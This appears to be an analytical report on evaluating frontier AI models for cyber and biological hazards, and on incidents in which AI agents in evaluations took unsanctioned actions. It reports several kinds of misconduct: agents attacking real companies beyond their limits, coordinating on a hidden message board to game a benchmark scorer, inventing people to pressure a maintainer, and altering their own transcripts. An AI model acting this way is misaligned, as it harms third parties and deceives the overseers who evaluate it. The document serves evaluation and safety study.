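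Other comparisons exaggerate the effect of the training. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, while Astra refused all of them, so that gap may reflect refusals more than skill. GPT-6 Cyber also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for Sol using the same testing system. But Sol is a general model, so the difference reflects both a generation of progress and specialised training.

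### How far to trust the classification

OpenAI judged its own model. It chose the targets, decided what counted as hardened and withheld the products' names because their owners may not have fixed the flaws yet. The company had reasons both to avoid a Critical classification and to want one. The classification delayed parts of Astra's development and obliged OpenAI to add safeguards, but it is also good publicity for a company that sells security tools.

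The best check comes from the maintainers who receive the bug reports. Mozilla classified 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber as high severity, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. This is indirect evidence about Astra, on which GPT-6 Cyber is based. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautions that independent verification of GPT-6 Cyber's results is still limited.

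Those Firefox fixes don't cast doubt on the attribution, because the same exploit works for whoever holds it. Some people would still dispute the word "hazard", since the model that can break the browser has also made it safer for millions of users. That benefit is a good reason to give defenders early access, which OpenAI does through a programme called Daybreak. Which side benefits depends on who gets the model first and how quickly maintainers can respond. Maintainers may struggle to keep up. When OpenAI announced its 948 Linux exploits, it had disclosed 304 critical findings and was still working on other fixes.

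It is much less certain how far Astra would help a real attacker. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government post on using frontier models for cyber defence, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to real-world use. OpenAI's experts supplied source code and a laboratory, and the benchmark results in its announcement are for Astra with Daybreak access, not the ordinary product. Measuring the help to attackers directly would require an uplift study. Irregular estimates that, at equal prices per token, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. This is useful, but it compares Astra only with another model, not with people doing the work themselves.

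Uplift matters less here than in biology, however, because both conditions for Critical describe a model that needs almost no human help. If Astra can go from a one-line goal to a working browser exploit by itself, a novice with full access would have most of what an expert has, at least for that part of an attack. The attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and find a use for the exploit.

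### Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic also publishes high cyber scores, but they do not show whether its models would meet OpenAI's conditions. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. This result ranks the two models but does not compare either with a threshold, and Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold in August.

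The evidence on Mythos 5.2 covers both old and new flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Mythos therefore missed a little over half as many as Opus did. But memory could contribute to both scores, as it did to Astra's on ExploitBench, and the benchmark tests whether a model can find a flaw, which is easier than exploiting it. The benchmark can't establish whether either model has a novel offensive capability.

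New flaws are more informative. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans of Firefox. These reports make it likely that Mythos 5.2 is very good at finding zero-days, but the exploit condition also requires turning them into working attacks on hardened systems.

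To show that its model could not do this, a developer would need a long, well-equipped attempt with the safeguards off to fail. Even then, the result would depend on how long the evaluators kept trying. If OpenAI's experts had stopped the browser test after 24 hours, they would have recorded a failure.

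## Confirming a biological hazard

OpenAI's experts confirmed Astra's browser exploit by running it. Nobody can do the equivalent in biology. To find out for certain whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators would have to let someone make one. An exploit can be tested safely on an isolated copy of a browser, but any copy of a dangerous virus is as dangerous as the original. Even with a finished sample, evaluators couldn't be certain how much harm it could do, because that depends on how it spreads among people.

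Evaluators also can't publish as much about biological hazards as about software flaws. When a model finds a flaw in a browser, the maintainers can fix it, and the details then become fairly harmless. A new idea for causing a pandemic has no quick fix, so evaluators would have good reason to keep it secret. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the evidence on trust.

### Substitutes for the forbidden experiment

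Evaluators instead use safe tasks that resemble some part of the work. The table lists these tests in order, starting with those furthest from real harm.

| Substitute | What a good result shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model can answer questions that specialists find hard | Turning answers into a plan, and carrying it out |
| Agent tasks | The model can complete long pieces of computer work in biology | All the physical work |
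| Expert exercises | Skilled people with the model write plans that other experts rate highly | Whether the plans would work |
| Laboratory trials with harmless organisms | People with the model complete real laboratory work more often | Obtaining dangerous materials, handling them and using them |

Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has checked AI-written protocols in real laboratories. This helps to separate whether the instructions are right from whether an inexperienced person can follow them, two questions that a trial with novices mixes together.

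OpenAI used a simulated laboratory in its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results, which would take weeks in a real laboratory. It planned the experiment, operated the instruments, dealt with mistakes and interpreted the data, and nobody steered it once a run had started.

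A simulation doesn't depend on a novice's lab skills, so a failure is better evidence about the model. But it also leaves out any difficulty its designers didn't think to include, and this one assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility that few attackers would have. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift, so even a perfect run would not automatically have settled whether the uplift was concerning.

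### What GPT-6.2 Astra's scores show

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment that combined question sets, agent tasks, a refusal test and questioning by virologists. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Eighteen days is enough to run automated tests and question a model by hand, but much too short to recruit novices and watch them work in a laboratory. An assessment on this timetable will therefore lean towards the top rows of the table.

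SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of difficult questions drawn from virology research and laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

Some of SecureBio's tests use a multiple-response format, which gives credit for a question only if the model selects all the correct answers. This format can exaggerate differences in knowledge, so a model that scores three times as high as an expert does not necessarily know three times as much virology. Suppose that each question contains five statements to judge. Someone who is right about each statement 74% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), while someone who is right 91% of the time will score about 62%. Under these assumptions, the model leads the expert by 17 percentage points per statement, which is still a big advantage but a less dramatic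 one than the headline scores suggest.

The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to answer correctly through shortcuts, so test-taking tricks are a less likely explanation for the high score.

The changes from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra are small and mixed. The newer model gained roughly three percentage points on both versions of the VCT and improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but it did worse on a test of molecular biology and one of highly specialised biological knowledge. An evaluator looking for a specific hazard might find this pattern suspicious, because scores rose in the two subjects closest to biological weapons and fell in the broader ones.

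The small size of the gain is evidence against that reading. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that were built on the same checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. Their VCT scores ranged from about 59% to 62%, a spread about as large as the gain over GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio concluded that the model remained highly capable but was not a distinct step change in biology, which seems right.

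These scores exclude refused questions, which can distort comparisons between models. In an earlier SecureBio assessment, only Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 outscored the tested model on two of the question sets, and both had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Their lead may be real, or they may have answered mainly the easier questions.

The model also showed high ability without a jump on agent tasks. One task required it to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers that described them. The railfree variant, which has no biological safeguards, achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, exceeding the original tool on some tasks. Many legitimate researchers would welcome this skill. It is evidence that the model can do advanced computational biology, but a weapon would require much more than that.

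### The variant that stopped refusing

The assessment's most consequential finding concerned refusals. SecureBio gave the variants an agent task involving high-risk biological work. The model can refuse such requests by itself, and OpenAI's separate filters can also block the exchange. Testers have to switch off the filters to see whether the model itself refuses.

| Version | Safeguards in force | Requests refused |
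|---|---|---|
| Earlier pre-release checkpoints, including GPT-6 Astra | The model's own refusals | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, first variant | The model's own refusals | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, updated variant | The model's own refusals | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, three production configurations | Filters as well | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, railfree | None | 0% |

With its filters off, GPT-6 Astra refused every request, so its raw score would have been 0%. The railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the task. If GPT-6.2 Astra with its filters off did equally well on the 97.9% of requests it accepted, its raw score would have been about 68%. An evaluator looking only at completed tasks might have thought that GPT-6.2 Astra had acquired a dangerous new skill.

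Two comparisons rule this explanation out. The first is between the railfree versions of the two models, which shows what each can do without guardrails. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8%, three points higher than its successor. The older model could already do the task at least about as well, but had refused to do it.

The second comparison is between variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that, according to SecureBio, share the same checkpoint but have different safeguard configurations. The first variant refused 2.1% of requests and the updated one refused all of them, so the safeguards must account for the difference. This is about as clear as attribution gets in biology, and SecureBio did not need to establish how dangerous the task was to make it.

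The comparisons show where the fault is but not how it arose. A mistake in refusal training or a missing instruction, for example, could produce this pattern. The 2.1% figure also makes the behaviour look slightly worse than it was, because in some cases the first variant replaced the hazardous part of the request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio points out that a user might still be able to apply that help to the original problem, so this response doesn't count as a refusal, but it is less dangerous than full cooperation.

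If SecureBio had tested only the production configurations, it would have seen 100% refusals and missed the problem. The filters protected ordinary users, but the fault still mattered because attackers sometimes find ways around filters, and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the filters once in 100 attempts and past the model's own refusals once in 10. If the two layers fail independently, it gets past both once in 1,000 attempts. Without the model's refusals, it would succeed about ten times as often.

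SecureBio told OpenAI about its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. If a new capability had caused these findings, restoring the refusals would not have removed it, and OpenAI would have had to reconsider how much protection the model needed.

### Novices in the laboratory

A model's high scores don't measure how much it helps a person. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in the laboratory trial mentioned in the virology example. The trial, published in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

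If the groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages mean that four people finished with AI and five without, so one more success in the AI group would have erased most of the difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth and with AI nearly tripling it.

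The individual tasks provide more information because more people succeeded at them. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval around that estimate is also consistent with no effect. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for the whole sequence. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each of three successive tasks, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely, just inside the rough interval for the sequence.

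The trial does rule out very large effects. If the AI models had enabled 30% of novices to complete the sequence, about 23 people in the AI group should have finished instead of four. So mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, even though they already did well on biology questions. Taken with the protocol-writing study cited by CSIS, this result suggests that models help novices much more with writing instructions than with carrying them out.

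The trial's implications for later models are less clear. GPT-6.2 Astra came out more than a year after the models Hong and colleagues used, and it may give much better laboratory advice. Users have also had more practice working with AI. But if poor technique was the main reason the novices failed, a more knowledgeable model might not help them much.

One trial can't distinguish between these possibilities because it gives only one point on the curve relating a model's test scores to its users' success in the laboratory, and estimating a slope takes at least two. The obvious next step would be to repeat the same tasks with old and new models, but this would need many more people, because detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% probability takes about 320 participants in each group. Effects are easier to detect on tasks that about half of novices can complete, so using those would require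 fewer participants, but such tasks would be less closely related to the hazard.

Until someone runs such a trial, the null result is a poor reason to be less cautious. Developers adopted their precautionary biology classifications in 2025 because they couldn't rule out serious uplift, and a trial this small can't rule it out either.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic divides chemical and biological capability into two levels. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons. A CB-2 model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

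The trial by Hong and colleagues has some bearing on CB-1 but almost none on CB-2, because a skilled team would already know how to do the laboratory work. Such a team might lack a good idea, or the judgement to tell a good idea from a bad one.

When evaluators test a model on a known hazard, they can check its answers against published research. To test whether a model could identify a novel hazard, they need a threat that they already understand but that can't have been in the model's training data. Very few people know of such a threat, and they shouldn't put it in test questions.

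Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, used a rare case in which scientists were about to publish a report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. Before the report came out, he asked graduate-trained biologists to predict what would happen if someone released these bacteria. The ten who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not significantly more accurate than those who used web search.

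With so few participants, only a very large effect would have been visible, and the model is long out of date. The method is still good because the answers could not have leaked into the training data, but it works only once for each threat. After the report appeared, later models could learn about mirror bacteria in training, so a correct prediction would no longer show that they had worked it out.

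OpenAI has applied the same principle to harmless science. Its Bio-Probe evaluation, which Turner also describes, uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not yet made public. The model reads about each experiment and estimates the probability that its results support a given hypothesis. A model that did this well could keep a research team from wasting time on bad ideas, which is part of what CB-2 covers. But 21 results are too few to distinguish between models of similar ability, and a model that predicts ordinary experiments well may still be poor at inventing weapons.

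For a more direct test, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra in a secure setting. They tried to elicit sensitive, non-public information about existing and novel threats. They concluded that the model "shows weakness" in open-ended threat ideation and struggles to combine known concepts into novel scenarios.

This is useful evidence because the two experts are among the few people who could recognise a dangerous new idea from the model. But it depends on their private judgement, and OpenAI has good reason not to publish the details. The experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge at an early stage of the search. We can therefore infer little from the result about what a team of specialists could achieve with the same model by guiding it towards a promising idea and correcting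 its mistakes.

### The expert exercises on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's exercises come closer to the situation CB-2 describes, because skilled people work with the model at length. The company released its latest models for difficult technical work on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Any finding about Mythos's capabilities therefore applies to Fable with its safeguards removed.

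The Mythos 5.2 system card describes two scenarios with 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare earths. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said that they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

Graders estimated that the same work would take 15 working days, or about 120 hours, without the model, so a participant who used the full 16 hours worked about 7.5 times as fast. For Opus 5.5, the estimate of 8.4 days gives a factor of about 4.

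Neither result comes from people who attempted the task without the model. Participants may be poor judges of what they could have done alone, just as Anthropic's employees may be poor judges of how much faster AI makes them. A control group would show whether people can finish the work in 16 hours without the model, even if they find it unpleasant.

The low feasibility scores, none above 3 out of 10, suggest the opposite, even though the highest-rated report came from a team of phage experts. So Mythos 5.2 made people much faster at writing plans that probably wouldn't work. Anthropic attributes this to failures of judgement. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging novelty and which technical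 details matter.

If that diagnosis is right, it is a good argument against CB-2. The expertise Anthropic worries about consists largely of knowing which ideas are worth pursuing, and a team without this expertise can't easily correct a model that also lacks it.

But the exercise doesn't fully isolate the model's judgement. The teams also reported significant operational problems, some of which Anthropic traces to its products and to the way the model used tools. These could have lowered the feasibility scores, just as a bad harness lowers a benchmark score. A well-resourced attacker would have time to fix such problems. The highest score, 3 out of 10, is therefore better evidence of what the teams achieved in those conditions than of the most they could have achieved.

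### How much evidence stands behind the verdict

Anthropic has become less confident in judging successive models to be below CB-2. In June 2026 it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably did not reach CB-2, but criticises how heavily that conclusion relies on the opinions of a few people. The exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. With so few, replacing one strict grader with a lenient one could noticeably change the result.

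More automated tests for CB-2 would help, but Anthropic has had few of them. When it assessed Mythos Preview in April, it combined expert red-teaming, two biology uplift trials and several automated tests, but the model's system card lists only one automated evaluation for CB-2. As far as the outside reviewers know, Anthropic introduced its most recent automated test for that level in May.

The reviewers also suspect that this test, which involves modelling and designing RNA sequences, underestimates the model's ability. Human participants spend up to two or three hours on it, while the model gets two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. At Fable 5.1's public price, those tokens cost about $50, which the reviewers estimate is what Anthropic pays a research scientist for 20 minutes of work or less. They calculate that the humans received between 2 and 10 times the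 model's total resources. Models often do better on hard tasks with a larger budget, so Anthropic could settle the question by raising the budget and checking whether the score rises.

The reviewers' most serious complaint is that Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological capabilities, although it gave outsiders a similar checkpoint to test for other risks. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows why independent assessment matters, since its team found a fault within four days of gaining access and the developer corrected it before release.

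### The missing threshold

Anthropic did not name in advance a score that would have led it to classify Mythos 5.2 as CB-2. Critics can fairly object that a test is weak if no result could fail it. The graders' time estimate rose between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which came out less than two months apart. If it rose by the same proportion twice more, it would reach about 48 working days, and nobody outside Anthropic can say whether that would be enough for a CB-2 classification.

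The lack of a fixed point is especially risky when the company compares each model with the last one. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that disqualified the earlier model from CB-2. That argument is sensible for a single release, but after a series of modest improvements, a model could be far beyond the one Anthropic originally assessed without any single step looking alarming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons among its policy changes, so verdicts from before and after the update may not be strictly comparable.

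Anthropic's approach has a reasonable defence. A feasibility score depends on the graders, the scenario and the participants' skill, and a rule such as "CB-2 begins at 5 out of 10" would make the score look more precise than it is. The company has also described the weaknesses it considers disqualifying, which gives outsiders some idea of what would change its mind. If a model reliably distinguished new ideas from trivial variations, and important details from unimportant ones, much of the case for rating it below CB-2 would be gone.

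Anthropic could still commit to a threshold without choosing an arbitrary number. CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so the natural comparison is with specialists. A group of them could plan a safe stand-in task without AI, while competent scientists from neighbouring fields planned the same task with the model. Graders would score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Anthropic could announce beforehand that it would treat the model as CB-2 if the scientists using it scored within, say, 1.5 points of the specialists.

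This would also make the existing scores easier to interpret. A score of 3 out of 10 is reassuring if real specialists score 8, but alarming if they score 4. The required sample size is manageable. If scores typically vary by 1.5 points from one submission to the next, 16 submissions in each group would be enough to detect a true gap of 1.5 points about 80% of the time. Anthropic already recruits 16 participants for each scenario, although it would need more if they worked in teams.

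## Tracing the cause of unsanctioned actions

In the cyber and biology tests described so far, evaluators asked for the dangerous behaviour and measured how well the model produced it. In July 2026, evaluators learned that models in several cyber tests had taken unsanctioned actions, including attacks on real companies. An action is unsanctioned if it goes beyond the limits the evaluator set or intended.

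An unsanctioned action is hard to classify because it may be evidence of several things at once. The model needs some skill to carry it out and some readiness to ignore its limits, and a faulty test may have given it the reason or the opportunity. Classification is even harder in cyber tests because the evaluator has told the model to break into a computer, so the only difference between obedience and misbehaviour may be which computer it attacks.

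Counting incidents doesn't separate a model's skill from its readiness to attack. The chance of a successful unsanctioned attack is the chance that the model tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A reckless model that tries in half its runs and succeeds in a fifth of those attempts will attack successfully in 10% of runs. So will a highly skilled model that tries in 10% of runs and always succeeds. Training both models to respect limits would deal with most of the danger from the reckless one, but the skilled one would still be very useful to a criminal who got past its safeguards.

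### The AISI incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. General network monitoring detected them, because AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. At that point, a human intruder or a misbehaving program could have caused the transfers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff soon found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). They stopped the tests within about an hour and reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, in which seven models had attempted two cyber ranges.

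The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. In the worst case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
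| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would appear by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and other leftovers, and later agents found and used them. Sol's single bad run was connected too, since OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left where anyone could find it.

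If four of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong did so only because an earlier agent had left something to build on, excluding them leaves problems in 5 of 39 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for Sol. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

The prompts also differed from run to run. In a number of runs, a configuration error made the challenge look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. If Mythos 5 received more of these prompts than Sol did, the prompts explain some of the gap. They can't explain all of it, because in other runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

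AISI's limits on the agents were incomplete. Its prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but it didn't say how they could use the open internet, which AISI had made available so they could download tools. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides human decisions like this one. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

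Mitchell is right that AISI's choices made the incident possible. But AISI gave all seven models a hacking task, and five of them took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs. At Mythos 5's rate of 21%, that result would have been extremely unlikely. So the model matters too, although these runs alone don't show whether the other five were more restrained or just less able to think of such an attack.

AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. When someone challenged its code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. That looks like deliberate deception, but an agent that believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise might have done the same.

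### Who attacked Hugging Face, and why

The explanation of the Hugging Face break-in changed several times in six weeks. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its systems, but the agent's owner was still unknown. According to The Record, safety filters on commercial models blocked analysis of the attack code, so Hugging Face had to use a model it ran itself.

On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI led staff to their own agents, and the next day they connected those agents to the break-in. OpenAI then announced that its models had been responsible, during an internal test with reduced refusals. The usual explanation, which Willison (2026) gave on his technology blog, was that the models were trying to get the solutions to the benchmark they were taking.

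A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents had a different motive and mainly wanted to understand how the test would be scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secrets, or "flags", that ExploitGym asks for without breaking into the target programs. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended security flaw, and using that flaw was impossible in many of their tasks. They hoped records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to fool the check.

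OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so attacking another company gained them nothing.

The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If the agents had been looking for answers, OpenAI could have prevented a repeat by restricting access to the answers. That would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were trying to avoid being caught.

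OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI is describing the agents' cheating as a whole. It also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flags, because of what they believed about the scorer. This supports Wijk and colleagues' reading, at least for the attack itself.

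#### What the investigators could see

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was lost, except where they note it.

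The investigators could not run the main model, an internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved (GPT-5.6 Sol made up the rest). They could therefore read what it had done but not test what it would have done in different circumstances. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, such as missing a large amount of data and inventing differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. Since Sol had taken part in the attack, the investigators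 could not rule out that it was misleading them on purpose.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because agents had altered the record of their actions in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

These problems affect some conclusions more than others. The finding about motive rests mostly on what hundreds of agents wrote in their reasoning and in messages to each other, and the investigators saw little interest among the agents in falsifying their reasoning. A few dozen more altered records would probably not change that finding. An analyst that makes excuses for the agents is a bigger concern, because the investigators relied on the analyst to choose which passages they read. If their account is biased, it is probably too charitable to the agents.

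#### How ready were the agents to attack?

About 700 agents joined the attack, but the rate of participation depends heavily on which agents are counted:

| Group of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched in these tests (at least 20,000, if "tens of thousands" is right) | 3.5% or less |
| The roughly 1,200 that used the message board | About 58% |
| The 533 that had used it for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% |

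The bottom row, where almost all the agents look willing, covers agents that had already spent hours looking for ways to cheat together. The top row includes many that never learned there was an attack to join. Each of the three figures measures propensity in a particular situation, not the model's propensity in general. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts it shared by searching for agents that had used the board, so the investigators can say little about why other agents never used it.

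Faulty tasks were clearly involved. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. This is strong evidence that agents looked for help because their tasks were hopeless, though unsolved tasks also tend to be the hardest and to keep agents working longest.

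Agents given hopeless tasks still responded differently. Some found the board, saw what the others were doing and left. "Clearly unethical. We won't," one reasoned. Others noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined anyway. The tests were at fault, but so were most of the agents on the board, because they were willing to continue after recognising the problem.

The attack also showed skill, since the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had reported that the model could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. The break-in doesn't refute that result, because most of the attackers were a different model and hundreds of them pooled their discoveries, but it shows a limit of testing agents one at a time. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that even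 a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

OpenAI could have started on this earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know how significant these observations were, so they treated the outage purely as a security problem. The cause they identified was real, but a different one produced the next incident.

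### Three breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own past tests, and within two days it had found three breaches in six runs, the oldest from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had noticed them, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. An evaluator who counted only reported incidents would have concluded that these models had caused no breaches.

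Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all three incidents to the same fault. The prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access. When Claude came across real systems, it mistook them for part of the exercise.

The models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it came to recognise that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
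- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned beforehand that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

The newest model was the one that stopped, but Anthropic is rightly cautious about inferring a trend towards better behaviour, because each model faced a different scenario. The counts are also very small. Four bad outcomes in four runs are compatible with any true rate above about 47%, and one good outcome in a single run is compatible with almost any rate.

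Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The false prompt convincingly explains how they began. An OpenAI model tested by Irregular made much the same mistake when it attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. When models from two developers go wrong in the same way, the environment is the most likely cause. The attacks also needed little skill, because the companies had left openings such as weak passwords.

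But the prompt doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 is a harder case. It was mistaken about its situation, but it had already worked out the consequences of being wrong, and it still made extensive efforts to publish the package. Anthropic accepts that this fell short of how it wants Claude to behave, whatever Claude believed.

### Changing one factor at a time

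Transcripts can suggest a cause, but a model's written reason doesn't prove why it acted. To test a suspected cause, an evaluator can rebuild the situation in a sealed environment, change one factor, and see whether the behaviour changes.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible task | Make the task solvable | Its apparent difficulty |
| Unclear limits | State what is off limits | The technical opportunity to break the rule |
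| A belief that nothing is real | Give the model evidence that a target is real | The target, which stays simulated |
| Influence from other agents | Remove their messages and leftovers | Time and computing budget |
| Lack of skill, hiding a readiness to attack | Make the forbidden route easier | The rule against it |

AISI has tested whether unclear limits lead to unsanctioned actions. After its July incident, it built a simulated version in which a model faces a difficult cyber challenge, earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate the results of the tested model's actions, so it can't reach a real system. In results published by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more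 explicitly.

Chance can't explain a thirtyfold drop, so the missing rule was a major cause of the behaviour in this simulation. But the drop doesn't show that Astra had misunderstood what the evaluators wanted. In runs chosen because they were likely to go wrong, Astra reasoned about the limits every time and often attacked anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. It seems to have treated an unclear rule as a permissive one. An instruction can prevent this only if its author anticipates the problem.

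OpenAI reports an even larger effect from the conditions of use. In a test it built after the break-in, a model's tendency to compromise surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This is reassuring about ordinary use but less helpful for finding the cause, because the software and instructions changed together and either could be responsible.

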